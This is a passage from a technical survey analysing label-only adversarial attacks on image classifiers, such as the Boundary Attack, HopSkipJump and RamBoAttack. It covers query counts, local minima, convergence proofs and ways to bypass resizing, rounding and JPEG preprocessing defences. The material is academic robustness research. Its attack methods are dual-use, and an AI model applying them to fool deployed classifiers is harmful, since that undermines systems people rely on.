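| Shrink from 1,024 to 224, bicubic | 25.7 | 5.8 |

Simple geometry explains two of these rows. Nearest-pixel shrinking keeps about one pixel in 21. If the perturbation covers all pixels evenly, it has to be √21 ≈ 4.6 times as long to have the same effect on the pixels that remain, and 4.6 × 4.6 is almost exactly the 21.2 in the table. Sitawarin and colleagues make the same calculation for cropping and predict an increase of 14%. In principle the walk could remove the useless part of the perturbation, because discarded pixels can return to their original values without changing the label. But it can only do this through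 random moves, and in practice it removes little of it.

An attacker who knows the preprocessing step can avoid the waste. If the system shrinks images to 224 × 224 pixels, the attacker runs the whole attack on images of that size, which the system leaves unchanged. The attacker then finds the smallest change to the large original that makes it shrink to the same result. For the nearest-pixel method, this means altering only the pixels that the system keeps.

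The attacker can also identify the preprocessing step from labels alone. Sitawarin and colleagues first search for two images that differ by one brightness level in one colour value but get different labels, which takes about 40 queries. Almost any further disturbance will change one of the labels. They then guess a preprocessing step and alter both images in ways that this step would erase. The labels stay the same if the guess is right, but one of them soon changes if it is wrong. On models hosted by Hugging Face, a public repository, they needed about 49 queries on average to identify a common resizing method and 632 when they allowed any size from 200 to 800 pixels.

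*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* describes a label-only attack that accounts for scaling, and reports that most defences designed for the scaling step are ineffective against it.

Rounding is harder to bypass because the network never receives the values in between. When Sitawarin and colleagues rounded every value to one of 16 levels, HopSkipJump's mean distance rose from 3.6 to 9.7. JPEG compression at quality 60 raised it to 9.2. A modified attack, which applies the same preprocessing to its probes and calculates the direction from the results, reduced these distances to 3.1 and 1.5. Both are below the 3.6 for the network without preprocessing, so these steps made the system easier to fool once the attack accounted for them. Sitawarin and colleagues did not run the Boundary Attack in this part of the study.

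At HopSkipJump's default probing radius, even ordinary 8-bit rounding could remove a probe's changes to nearly all of an image's values. At a distance of 10 from an ImageNet original, each probe changes a typical value by less than one twenty-thousandth of a brightness level. Assuming the fractional parts are evenly spread, only about five of the 150,528 values would differ from the current image after rounding. The answers would then depend mostly on those few values. Larger probes avoid this problem and also help against noise.

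Chen and colleagues tested an extreme case: a classifier that first turned every MNIST pixel fully black or fully white and then applied a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Neither stage has a useful gradient. With the cut-off at 0.5, changes smaller than 0.4 had no effect on more than 91% of pixels. HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 3 after 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack was still at 5 after 25,000. Both found adversarial images without a smooth boundary, but the Boundary Attack's random walk wasted many queries on moves that changed nothing.

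White-box attackers can defeat these defences much more easily. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes attacks that average gradients over random crops and, when computing the gradient, treat rounding or JPEG compression as if it left the image unchanged. Against one set of such defences, these attacks succeeded on every image in the targeted setting. Input transformations therefore have nearly the opposite effect to distillation, because they hinder an attacker who sees only labels more than a well-prepared one who has the weights.

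### Answers are informative only near the boundary

Chen and colleagues point out that every existing label-only attack has to query the model near the boundary, and they suggest two countermeasures. A defender could restrict such queries, or add an "unknown" label for images on which the classifier is unsure. The "unknown" label would create a wide strip between the original label and any confident wrong one. An attacker who needs a confident wrong label could still search along the far edge of the strip, but the closest image that succeeds would be farther from the original.

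Restricting the queries is plausible because they resemble one another. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) calls label-only access the most realistic setting for an attack, but notes that it has the drawback of requiring up to tens of thousands of highly similar queries. A better algorithm can reduce that number but cannot entirely remove the similarity, because each answer gives the attacker at most one bit, and only images close to the boundary, and hence to the current image, give nearly that much.

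## How many queries the walk needs

An attack that learns at most one bit per query needs many queries. Brendel and colleagues ran three attacks on ResNet-50 and counted the forward passes (each computes the network's output for one image) and backward passes (each computes a gradient) that each attack used. The table gives averages over 20 images.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
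| DeepFool | about 7 | about 37 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Boundary Attack | 1,200,000 | 0 |

DeepFool is a gradient-based attack that treats the classifier as if it were linear. Under that assumption, it calculates the distance to the boundary with each other label, steps towards the nearest boundary, and repeats until the label changes. If the classifier were linear, one step would be enough, so DeepFool's 7 forward passes suggest that the boundaries near a photograph are not strongly curved.

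Each forward pass in the Boundary Attack is one query. The attack used about eight queries per pixel value, as many as ZOO's formula requires to estimate four full gradients. At one query per second, a run would take two weeks.

These counts are for complete runs, and an attacker who only wants an imperceptible perturbation can stop much sooner. Brendel and colleagues plotted the distance from the original against the number of queries for 12 images, on an axis extending to two million, and concluded that very few steps were enough to make the perturbation almost imperceptible. In a targeted attack starting from a photograph of a dalmatian, people could clearly recognise the original cat after about 10,000 queries and saw no trace of the dog, while the classifier still labelled the image "dalmatian". Recognising the cat is a weaker test than imperceptibility, since people can recognise a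 cat through visible noise.

Maho and colleagues estimate that the Boundary Attack needs around a million queries per image, compared with tens of thousands for HopSkipJump and a few thousand for the fastest attack before their own. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the progress, because the Boundary Attack figure is for a run to convergence, while the figures for the later attacks come from experiments that allowed fewer queries.

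### Progress in one iteration

We can use the flat-boundary model to explain why the first improvements take few queries and the last ones take many. The calculation below is not in the papers. As before, the boundary is at distance D from the original, the current image is on the boundary at distance r from the original, and cos θ = D/r.

Rearranging the earlier condition for a complete proposal shows how large the source step can be:

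ε ≤ δ·tan θ·Z/√n − δ²/2,

where Z is a standard normal number. Suppose r = 10D and δ = 0.03 for an ImageNet image. A draw with Z = 1 leaves room for a source step of 0.03% of the distance, and one with Z = 2 leaves room for 0.11%. If Z is below about 0.6, no source step can succeed.

The attack has to choose ε without knowing Z. With the best step sizes from the earlier calculation, δ ≈ 1.19·tan θ/√n and ε = δ²/2, about 12% of attempts succeed. Multiplying that share by ε gives the average progress:

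average fall in ln r per iteration ≈ k·tan²θ/n, with k ≈ 0.08.

The tangent is squared because the best δ is proportional to tan θ and the best ε to the square of δ.

This value of k does not account for slack. A draw with Z = 2 may allow a longer source step than the attack takes, which leaves the image slightly inside the adversarial region and makes the next attempt easier. If the attack could always take the longest source step that Z allows, the average would be largest at k ≈ 0.20. Carrying slack from one attempt to the next cannot give a higher value, so the true value for ideal step sizes should lie between 0.08 and 0.20.

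### From one iteration to a whole run

Since tan²θ = r²/D² − 1, progress slows as the image approaches the original. If we treat the many small steps as continuous, the distance after t iterations from a starting distance r₀ satisfies

1 − D²/r² = (1 − D²/r₀²)·exp(−2kt/n).

When the start is very far away, the factor in front is almost 1, and

r/D ≈ 1/√(1 − exp(−2kt/n)).

For ImageNet images this gives the following distances.

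| Iterations | r/D with k = 0.08 | Angle θ with k = 0.08 | r/D with k = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.7 | 84° | 6.1 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | 71° | 2.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.24 | 36° | 1.04 |

The left side of the exact formula equals sin²θ, so sin θ shrinks by the same percentage in every iteration. The distance is D/cos θ, so a small change in angle near 90° changes it greatly. Turning the perturbation from 89° to 84° shortens it from 57D to 9.6D. Later in the walk, when θ is smaller, a 5° turn shortens it far less.

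While r is still many times D, it falls roughly as 1/√t, so the total number of iterations must quadruple to halve it. Near the end, the excess r − D halves about every 0.69·n/(2k) iterations. For k = 0.08, that is about 650,000 iterations for an ImageNet image and 13,000 for a CIFAR-10 image.

Each iteration uses one query in the minimal version. The fuller version uses about 1.3 at the best step sizes, because only the 28% of sideways candidates that survive need a second query. At that rate, the 1.2 million queries on ResNet-50 would correspond to about 940,000 iterations, which should bring the image to between 4% and 26% above the smallest distance. The measured count is therefore consistent with a nearly finished run, but only loosely, because it also depends on the stopping rule.

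The targeted example is also consistent with the model, under which the image is at a distance of 7 to 11 times D after 10,000 queries. If D is about 1.2, the median length that Brendel and colleagues' targeted attacks reached on VGG-19, the perturbation changes a typical pixel value by six to nine brightness levels, and most people would still recognise a cat through that much noise.

### Which way the assumptions err

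The model makes four simplifications, and they don't all push the estimate in the same direction.

- The boundary is flat. Maho and colleagues cite experimental evidence that the boundaries of deep networks are smooth and only slightly curved, which justifies the assumption over short distances. A whole run covers a much longer distance, and there the error can go either way. In an untargeted attack, for example, a proposal that misses the region of one wrong label may land in that of another, which saves queries. Near the end, uneven curvature costs extra queries.
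- The step sizes are always ideal. This makes the estimate too low. The real attack has to find good step sizes by trial and error, and a program that held the sideways survival rate at 45% would need more than twice as many iterations.
- No pixel value reaches its limit. Clipping can bring an image closer to the original at no cost, but it can also undo part of the change that kept the image adversarial. Moreover, the nearest adversarial image with valid pixel values may be farther away than D, in which case the attack can never reach the distances in the table.
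- Slack is worth nothing. This makes the estimate for k = 0.08 too high, by a factor of at most about 2.5.

Assuming a very distant start hardly changes the total number of iterations. In the model, the walk for an ImageNet image takes fewer than a hundred iterations to come down to 100D from any greater distance. The small-step formulas are not accurate at these distances, and a real attack may need several hundred iterations, but even that is a tiny part of the total.

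### Does the cost grow with the number of pixels?

The formula depends on the number of iterations t only through t/n, where n is the number of pixel values, so the number of iterations needed to reach a given multiple of D is proportional to n. An ImageNet image should need 49 times as many iterations as a CIFAR-10 image. Doubling an image's width and height should quadruple the number of iterations.

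Searching fewer dimensions might save queries. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) restricts the Boundary Attack's noise to coarse, smooth patterns. It uses the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, and draws random values only for the longest waves. Keeping an eighth of the frequencies in each direction reduces the search 64-fold, from 150,528 dimensions to 2,352.

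In tests on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50, the ordinary attack needed a median of 4,020 queries to reduce the mean squared change per pixel value to 0.001, an L2 length of 12.27. The low-frequency version needed 1,128, a 3.6-fold saving, which is far less than 64-fold. Part of the saving arose because the low-frequency version also kept δ fixed and skipped the query after the sideways move. Counted in iterations, the saving is only about 1.8-fold.

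The flat-boundary model explains why removing dimensions may achieve so little. While r is much larger than D, the number of iterations needed to reach r is about

t ≈ n·D²/(2k·r²).

If the attacker searches a random subspace with 64 times fewer dimensions, a vector perpendicular to the boundary keeps only about an eighth of its length when projected onto that subspace. The nearest adversarial image in the subspace is then about eight times as far away. D² rises by a factor of 64 and n falls by a factor of 64, so the attacker saves no queries. A smaller search space helps only if it captures more of the perpendicular direction than a random subspace of the same size would.

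Low frequencies do contain more than their share of adversarial perturbations. When Guo and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack with the same restriction, the mean squared perturbation rose only 2.5-fold, from 2.78 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.94 × 10⁻⁵, and the attack still succeeded on every image. It succeeded on 95.5% of images with a sixteenth of the frequencies, but on only 56% with a thirty-second. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) found that the benefit came from the low frequencies themselves rather than from the smaller search space.

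Putting the 2.5-fold increase into the formula gives a predicted saving of 64/2.5 ≈ 26-fold, much more than Guo and colleagues measured. Their implementation probably accounts for part of the difference, because it tried several frequency ranges side by side before settling on one for each image, and it kept δ at 0.2. With a quarter of the frequencies in each direction, or 9,408 dimensions, the survival formula gives a 2% chance that a sideways candidate stays adversarial at r = 5D and practically none at 2D. With a thirty-second of the frequencies in each direction, or 147 dimensions, the chance at 2D is about 24%. This matches their observation that runs with more frequencies improved quickly for about 2,500 iterations and then stalled, while runs with fewer frequencies kept improving.

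The formula also explains why the number of queries varies so much between images. If the boundary is three times as far away, the attack needs nine times as many iterations to reach the same length. In the experiment, the ordinary attack's query counts were spread over the whole range up to the 30,000-query limit.

This dependence on D² makes it hard to test the model's absolute numbers. If D is the length of the average Carlini and Wagner perturbation, about 2.05, the model predicts 10,000 to 26,000 iterations to reach a target that the median run reached in about 2,000. If D is instead the length of Brendel and colleagues' median perturbation on ResNet-50, about 0.12, the model predicts fewer than a hundred. These two values of D come from different attacks and different copies of the network, and one is an average while the other is a median. The measured count lies between the two predictions,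 so it neither confirms nor refutes the constant k.

### Comparison with the theory of evolution strategies

(1+1) evolution strategies typically need a number of attempts proportional to n. Akimoto, Auger and Glasmachers (2018) proved this for the one-fifth rule on the sphere function in *Drift Theory in Continuous Search Spaces*. The logarithm of the distance to the target point falls by an amount of order 1/n per attempt, so halving the distance takes a number of attempts proportional to n, however close the search already is.

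*The Quantum Sphere* (2026) gives the constant for large n. With noise of relative size a, suitably scaled, the average progress per attempt is

( a·φ(a/2) − (a²/2)·(1 − Φ(a/2)) ) / n,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the same function as in the survival formula. The maximum is 0.2025/n, at a success rate of 27%. A success rate of one fifth still gives 0.188/n, so the traditional rule loses only 7%.

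If the Boundary Attack can use all its slack on a flat boundary, it gives the same expression multiplied by tan²θ, which is the source of the upper value k ≈ 0.20. In both problems, a random move brings a gain proportional to its length and a loss proportional to the square of its length. The steady rate at which the evolution strategy reduces a distance applies to sin θ in the Boundary Attack, so the attack's distance from the original falls quickly at first and slowly later.

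Uneven curvature can slow convergence. In *Convergence Rate of the (1+1)-Evolution Strategy with Success-Based Step-Size Adaptation*, Morinaga, Fukuchi and colleagues (2021) studied convex quadratic functions, which are bowl-shaped but may be steeper in some directions than others. They proved that the strategy's progress per attempt is at least of order L/Tr(H), where L is the smallest curvature along any main axis of the bowl and Tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures along all axes. This ratio is 1/n in a round bowl, and about a tenth of that if one axis is ten times flatter than all the others.

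The end of the Boundary Attack is like a search for the bottom of a bowl. The bottom is the closest adversarial image, and the bowl's height is the squared distance to the original, which grows with sideways displacement along the boundary. By this analogy, a flat boundary is a best case because it makes the bowl round. If the boundary bends towards the original in some directions, the bowl is flatter in those directions, and the final approach takes more queries.

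The same four researchers extended the result beyond quadratics in *Convergence Rate of the (1+1)-ES* (2022). They proved that, in the long run, the logarithm of the distance falls per attempt by at most 1/n and by at least something on the order of L/(n·U), where L and U are lower and upper limits on the curvature. In their experiments on round bowls, the rate was roughly 0.1/n, about half the ideal value. The gap gives some idea of how much having to adjust the step size during the search slows progress.

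The theorems assume that the function has a single minimum and curves upwards in every direction, at least near that minimum. Either assumption can fail for a neural network. The theorems also require the function to be smooth at the minimum, but the attacker's function jumps to infinity at the decision boundary, where the best image lies. The theorems therefore make it plausible that the Boundary Attack needs a number of queries proportional to n, but they do not prove it.

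### How few queries could any attack need?

Could a cleverer attack avoid the dependence on n? Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, studied algorithms that minimise an unknown function by asking which of two points has the lower value. The answers may be wrong, but each is correct with probability at least 1/2 + μ. They proved that after T questions the expected error in the worst case is at least

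c₁·exp(−c₂·T/n),

where c₁ and c₂ do not depend on T or n. The number of questions must therefore grow in proportion to n, whatever the algorithm. If answers become less reliable as the two values get closer, as they do when Gaussian noise is added to the values, the error can fall no faster than √(n/T).

The bound is weak when most answers are correct. In the proof, c₂ = 128μ²/(1/2 − μ). If 95% of answers are correct, c₂ is about 518, and the bound allows the error to shrink by a factor of e every 290 questions at ImageNet size. If all answers are correct, c₂ is infinite and the bound doesn't limit how fast the error can shrink.

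For exact labels, a counting argument gives a more useful limit. (It is not in the papers.) After T yes-or-no answers, an attack can have reached at most 2ᵀ different final images. Suppose the boundary is flat, at distance D, and could face in any direction. A final image at distance ρD is adversarial only if its perturbation lies within an angle θ of the perpendicular direction, where cos θ = 1/ρ. In n dimensions, that covers a share of at most about (sin θ)ⁿ of all directions. To cover them all, the attack needs roughly

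T ≥ (n/2)·log₂( 1/(1 − 1/ρ²) ).

At ImageNet size, this limit is about 1,100 queries to get within a factor of 10 of the smallest distance, 31,000 for a factor of 2, and 190,000 for a factor of 1.1. The Boundary Attack's formula has the same form with a larger constant. With k = 0.08, the attack needs nearly nine times as many iterations as the limit at every distance, or about 270,000 for a factor of 2. On a flat boundary, a better label-only attack can therefore reduce the count by at most a factor of roughly nine, unless it starts with information about which way the boundary faces.

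SurFree, an attack by Maho and colleagues, searches the plane that contains the original, the current image and a new random direction, and moves to the closest adversarial point in that plane. They show that if the boundary is flat and every new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, SurFree reaches the nearest adversarial image after n − 1 directions. If it starts far away, its distance from the original should be about D·√(n/j) after j directions, or 3.9D after 10,000. But each direction takes several queries, first to determine which way to turn and then to find the best angle by binary search, so SurFree's advantage over the Boundary Attack is much smaller than it would be if each direction took one query.

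The limit for a flat boundary is far smaller than the worst-case bound of Nelson and colleagues, which is about 10^9,400 queries for a factor of 2. That bound is almost exactly 2ᵀ, where T is the flat-boundary limit. The gap comes from how much each answer can rule out. If the region with the original label is a huge ball around the original image, with one cap sliced off at an unknown position, a query that misses the cap rules out only a tiny share of the cap's possible positions. The attacker then has to try them almost one by one. With a flat boundary, a well-chosen query can rule out about half of the remaining directions.

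Nelson and colleagues' bound also becomes much weaker for rough approximations. At ImageNet size, it requires about 10¹³ queries to guarantee a factor of 50, but only about 1,900 to guarantee a factor of 100. They note that searching along the coordinate axes guarantees a factor of √n, which is about 388 at this size.

These limits describe the worst case over a class of functions, or an average over boundaries that could face any direction, so they don't predict how many queries a particular trained network needs. Jamieson and colleagues note that their lower bound also holds for larger classes that include non-convex functions, because enlarging a class can't make its worst case easier, but one trained network may still be much easier. Their queries also differ from those in the attack, where the attacker can compare two distances without a query and asks the network only whether an image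 is adversarial. An attacker who knows that smooth perturbations tend to work, or who has a substitute network's gradient, already has some of the information that the counting argument assumes must come from queries, and can therefore need fewer queries than its limit.

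## Where the walk stops: local minima and the choice of start

The flat-boundary model has only one place for the walk to end, the nearest adversarial image. On a real network, three different events can look like the end of a run:

- The walk reaches the nearest adversarial image, so no improvement is possible.
- The walk reaches a local minimum. No small move brings the image closer to the original image o, but a closer adversarial image exists elsewhere.
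- The walk stalls. Small moves would still help, but the steps have become so short that the distance hardly changes.

In all three cases the distance levels off and ε is close to zero, which Brendel and colleagues treat as convergence.

A stall is the easiest of the three to fix. A streak of bad luck can cause one, especially in Foolbox 3, which omits the original code's extra convergence check. Shi and colleagues' schedule can also cause one, because it never lengthens the steps. The attacker can restart from the last image with the step sizes reset to their initial values. If the distance falls again, the first run had stalled.

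### The line to the original meets the boundary at a right angle

On a smooth boundary, the line to o is perpendicular to the boundary at the nearest adversarial image and at any other local minimum. If the line were tilted, moving along the boundary in one direction would shorten the distance to o. A boundary point where the line to o is perpendicular to the boundary is called a stationary point. In the flat-boundary model, this is the point where the angle θ is zero.

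A stationary point is not always a minimum. Suppose it lies at distance r from o, and the boundary bends towards o with radius of curvature R in some direction. After a small slide of length s in that direction, the squared distance to o is about

r² + s²·(1 − r/R).

This calculation and the test below are not in the papers. If R is larger than r, sliding along the boundary increases the distance to o. If R is smaller than r, the boundary bends more sharply than the sphere around o, and sliding brings the image closer. The point is a local minimum only if the distance rises in every direction along the boundary. If it rises in some directions and falls in others, the point is a saddle. The walk can leave a saddle, but progress near it is slow because the boundary is almost perpendicular to the line to o.

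The survival formula can distinguish a stall from a stationary point. The attacker first moves the image as close to the boundary as possible with a binary search towards o, then tries sideways steps of various sizes. If the line to o is tilted from the boundary's normal, the share of candidates that remain adversarial approaches 50% as δ shrinks. At an exact stationary point on a flat boundary, practically none survive at any δ. Survival rates between these extremes give the tilt angle θ. For example, if a quarter of the candidates survive at δ = 0.001 for an ImageNet image, θ is about 16°, and on a flat boundary the image would still be 4% farther from o than necessary.

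This test can't distinguish a local minimum from the nearest adversarial image, because the labels around the two points follow the same pattern. The attacker has to search elsewhere to find out which one the walk has reached.

### How a walk gets trapped

Two flat boundaries are enough to create a local minimum where the walk can get stuck. Suppose images have two values, the original is o = (0, 0), and an image is adversarial if its first value is at least 2 or its second is at least 1. The two conditions could stand for two different wrong labels. The nearest adversarial image is (0, 1), at distance 1, but (2, 0), at distance 2, is a local minimum.

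A walk that starts at (4, 4) can move straight towards o until it reaches (1, 1), then slide along the horizontal boundary to (0, 1). A walk that starts at (4, −4), equally far from o, reaches the vertical boundary at (2, −2) and slides up to (2, 0). To get from there to the closer point (0, 1) without leaving the adversarial region, it would have to pass the corner at (2, 1), which is √5 ≈ 2.24 from o. The attack never accepts an increase in distance, so it cannot take this route.

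The adversarial images within 2.24 of o form two separate pieces. Once the walk is that close, small steps cannot take it from one piece to the other. A closer start is therefore not always better. The point (2, 0.5) is only 2.06 from o, but it lies in the wrong piece.

Only a large step could jump the gap. On the circle of radius 2 around o, the nearest image with a second value of 1 is 30° away from (2, 0), but a sideways step with δ = 0.01 turns the perturbation by only 0.6°. In an image with 150,528 values, even a large δ would not help, because at least half of the random direction's length would have to point along the second value, and the typical share is 1/388.

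More dimensions can also remove traps, since each one offers another possible way around the corner. If the adversarial region is convex, its only local minimum is the nearest adversarial image. In a linear classifier, the images with any one label form a convex region, so a targeted attack has no traps. Any traps in targeted attacks on neural networks must therefore come from the networks' non-linearity. An untargeted attack on a linear classifier can have one local minimum for each wrong label, or up to 999 with a thousand labels.

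Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2021), in *RamBoAttack*, tested a trap with the curved boundary

z₂ = (z₁ − 2)(z₁ − 1)²(z₁ + 1)³.

Points above the curve belong to the target class. The curve has two valleys, about 2 and 2.9 deep, separated by a ridge at z₁ = 1. Vo and colleagues ran each attack 100,000 times from one starting point, with different random numbers each time. The Boundary Attack and Sign-OPT never found the nearest adversarial point, and HopSkipJump found it in 2.5% of runs. All three could find it from other starting points. Randomness therefore did not get the Boundary Attack out of this local minimum, but the experiment does not measure how often attacks get stuck this way.

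### How much the end points differ

Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one image. The runs ended in essentially two different minima, at similar distances from the original image. The researchers described the attack as "very stable against the choice of the initial point".

For measuring robustness, it matters little which of two equally distant minima the attack finds. But ten runs on one image can easily miss a third, closer minimum. If one start in ten led to it, there would be a 35% chance that all ten runs missed it.

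*BOSH* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) used about 400 random starts on one MNIST image. Sign-OPT's final perturbations had lengths from 1.36 to 1.55, so the longest was 14% longer than the shortest. For Carlini and Wagner's gradient-based attack, the lengths ranged from 1.41 to 1.47, a difference of 4%. However, Sign-OPT's best runs found shorter perturbations than any run of the gradient-based attack.

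Xiao and colleagues think label-only attacks are more sensitive to the start because they stay on the boundary, whereas gradient-based attacks can cross it. This is plausible, since an attack that can pass through non-adversarial images could cross the gap in the two-wall example. The gradient-based attack may also have had a much narrower set of starts. This would be true if the 400 runs used the same scheme as another experiment in the paper, where the gradient-based attack started from points within 0.3 of the original and label-only attacks set off in random directions.

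The spread was far greater for gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Sign-OPT's results on one such model ranged from about 0.5 to 1.5. The boundary of such a model is made of flat pieces that meet at corners, so it has many places where a walk can get stuck.

### Running many starts at once

The obvious remedy is to run the attack from many starts and keep the best result, but this multiplies the number of queries. BOSH, the method of Xiao and colleagues, saves queries by abandoning poor runs early. It works with any attack that improves an image step by step:

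1. Start a pool of runs, usually 30, in random directions from the original.
2. Advance every run for a fixed interval, then discard the worst half.
3. Replace the discarded runs with new directions that resemble the successful ones, and repeat with longer intervals.

To choose the new directions, BOSH splits all the directions visited so far into the best 20% and the remaining 80%, and fits a probability distribution to each group. It draws 100 candidates from the first distribution and should keep the one with the highest ratio of likelihood under the first distribution to likelihood under the second. The paper's description gives the smallest ratio as the criterion in one place, but its proof requires the largest. The best final result usually came from one of these new directions rather than an original start.

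The table shows average L2 lengths over 100 images, with the average number of queries per image in brackets.

| Attack | Target | One start | With BOSH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | MNIST network | 1.13 (157,323) | 0.99 (1,673,837) |
| Boundary Attack | CIFAR-10 network | 0.15 (212,093) | 0.12 (2,239,488) |
| Sign-OPT | MNIST network | 1.07 (25,456) | 0.91 (252,014) |
| Carlini and Wagner | MNIST network | 0.96 | 0.91 |

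On MNIST, the Boundary Attack's perturbations became 12% shorter with nearly eleven times as many queries. A single run therefore noticeably overstates the smallest perturbation, but not by a large factor. Local minima do not explain all of this excess, because the Boundary Attack with BOSH still did worse than Sign-OPT with BOSH.

BOSH uses far fewer queries than plain restarts. Sign-OPT needed 100 independent starts and about 2.6 million queries to reach the same 0.91. Discarding poor runs without adding new directions gave 0.99 after 161,183 queries, so the new directions account for about half of the improvement over a single start.

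### Images that are hard from a particular start

These results are for untargeted attacks. Vo and colleagues found much larger differences in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. They called a pair of images hard if an attack that started from the second image was still not within 0.9 of the first after 50,000 queries. Other papers had reported typical distances below 0.3 after 10,000 queries. In one hard case, where the target label for an image of a car was "dog", Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump made no further progress even with 100,000 queries.

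Slow progress probably does not explain the Boundary Attack's hard cases on CIFAR-10. In the flat-boundary model, with ideal step sizes, 50,000 queries should bring an image of that size within about 8% of the smallest distance. At ImageNet size, the same number of queries would leave it at several times the smallest distance, so a large perturbation there is little evidence of a local minimum. Vo and colleagues did not compile a set of hard ImageNet cases for the Boundary Attack because it could not efficiently reach small perturbations on such large images.

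Vo and colleagues then took 100 hard pairs for each group of attacks and tried ten other starting images for each pair. The final distance depended strongly on the start for the Boundary Attack, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump. In one example with two photographs of dogs as starting images, the Boundary Attack did better from the first and the other two attacks did better from the second. So an attacker can't rank starting images without considering which attack will use them. Vo and colleagues know of no way to identify a good start in advance.

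Chen and colleagues had already suggested that targeted HopSkipJump may get trapped in a bad local minimum because it starts from an arbitrary image of the target class. Brendel and colleagues based their claim of stability on ten untargeted runs that, by their usual procedure, started from random noise. None of this directly contradicts that claim, but the claim does not extend to targeted attacks that start from photographs.

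RamBoAttack, Vo and colleagues' method, first runs a gradient-estimating attack such as HopSkipJump until progress slows. It then switches to a search called BlockDescent, which picks several small square blocks of the image at random and moves every value in them by a fixed amount towards the original. If the result is closer to the original, BlockDescent queries the classifier and keeps the result if the classifier still gives it the target label. A second round of gradient estimation refines the final image.

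Like the Boundary Attack, BlockDescent never accepts a longer perturbation. It can still escape points where the Boundary Attack's small random steps stop making progress, because it makes larger, localised changes and doesn't need the images in between to be adversarial.

RamBoAttack had about a tenth as many hard cases as Sign-OPT or HopSkipJump at thresholds from 0.9 to 1.1, and about half as many at 0.7. Testing on pairs that the other attacks failed on favours a new method, so Vo and colleagues also collected 115 pairs that were hard for RamBoAttack. Even on those, it found smaller perturbations than the other attacks. On the curved boundary above, RamBoAttack found the nearest point, or came close to it, in all 100,000 runs.

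### The missing convergence guarantee

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) objected in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* that the Boundary Attack "lacks convergence guarantees". Li and colleagues repeated the objection in their 2021 review, which shares two authors with the earlier paper.

The Boundary Attack's distance from the original image never rises and can't fall below the smallest adversarial distance, so it must approach some limit. This guarantee is weak, because the distance also approaches a limit when the steps shrink too fast and the walk converges to an arbitrary point. The 2017 paper contains no proof that the walk converges to a stationary point.

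Cheng and colleagues proved a convergence guarantee for their attack, OPT. They define g(v) as the distance from o to the boundary in direction v, measure it by binary search, and estimate its gradient from small changes to v. If the gradient of g changes smoothly and the measurements are accurate enough, the average squared length of the gradient falls below τ² within O(n/τ²) iterations. Under these conditions, OPT approaches a stationary point, but that point may still be a poor local minimum.

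They also wrote that the Boundary Attack takes exponential search time, but gave no argument for it. In the flat-boundary model, the attack's search time is proportional to n. Nelson and colleagues' worst-case bound is exponential, but it applies to any label-only attack guaranteed to get near the smallest L2 distance.

HopSkipJump's guarantee, Theorem 1 in Chen and colleagues, is similar. Let S be the score difference that is zero on the boundary and positive for adversarial images. The theorem assumes that:

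- the classifier has only two labels;
- S is twice differentiable, and its gradient changes at a limited rate within the starting distance of o;
- the gradient's length stays above some positive number everywhere on the boundary;
- the attack knows the true gradient and returns exactly to the boundary after each step.

If step t has length t^(−q) times the current distance, with q strictly between 1/2 and 1, the angle θ between the perturbation and the gradient satisfies

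1 − cos θ ≤ c·t^(q−1)

for some constant c. The angle therefore approaches zero, and the attack approaches a stationary point. Even with q just above 1/2, the bound is slow: halving the angle it allows takes about sixteen times as many steps.

The theorem does not cover the attack as used in practice. HopSkipJump has only a rough estimate of the gradient's direction. It also sets its initial step length with q = 1/2, just outside the range the theorem permits. Many standard networks contain units whose output has kinks, so S is not twice differentiable everywhere.

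The published proof also has a gap. It shows that the sum of t^(−q)·(1 − cos²θ)/cos θ over all steps is finite, but this does not imply the conclusion that the terms eventually become smaller than any fixed multiple of 1/t. For example, a series whose term is 1/t when t is a perfect square and 0 otherwise has a finite sum, yet infinitely many of its terms equal 1/t. The finite sum shows only that the angle gets arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, which is weaker than the stated bound.

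Maho and colleagues also show that if the boundary is smooth and convex, cycling repeatedly through a set of random directions leads SurFree to a local minimum. They rely on a known theorem about coordinate descent, a method that improves one direction at a time. Its expected convergence rate is essentially the same as the worst-case rate of ordinary gradient descent.

The Boundary Attack's lack of a proof is a smaller disadvantage than it sounds, because the guarantees for its rivals concern stationary points, under assumptions that real networks often violate. The experiments with different starts show that stationary points can be far from the best. More recent theoretical work also analyses other algorithms. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* analyses its own accelerated search over directions. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial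 Attack with Theoretical Foundations* describes TtBA, an attack that estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary and uses the boundary's curvature to detect local minima and escape them.

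## What the experiments measured

The Boundary Attack has no convergence proof, so the case for it rests on experiments. The 2017 paper measured how small a perturbation the attack finds with no limit on queries. Most later papers measured how small a perturbation it finds within a fixed number of queries, and it does much worse by that measure.

### The 2017 comparison

Brendel and colleagues attacked five networks. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used the small networks from Carlini and Wagner's paper and 1,000 randomly chosen images from each dataset. For ImageNet, they used 250 images and pretrained copies of VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3.

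Each attack's score is the median of ‖x − o‖₂²/n over all images, as in the distillation test, and a lower score is better for the attacker. Because the perturbation's length is squared, a score four times as high means a perturbation twice as long.

The untargeted test compared the Boundary Attack with three gradient-based attacks.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
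|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 4.2 × 10⁻² | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
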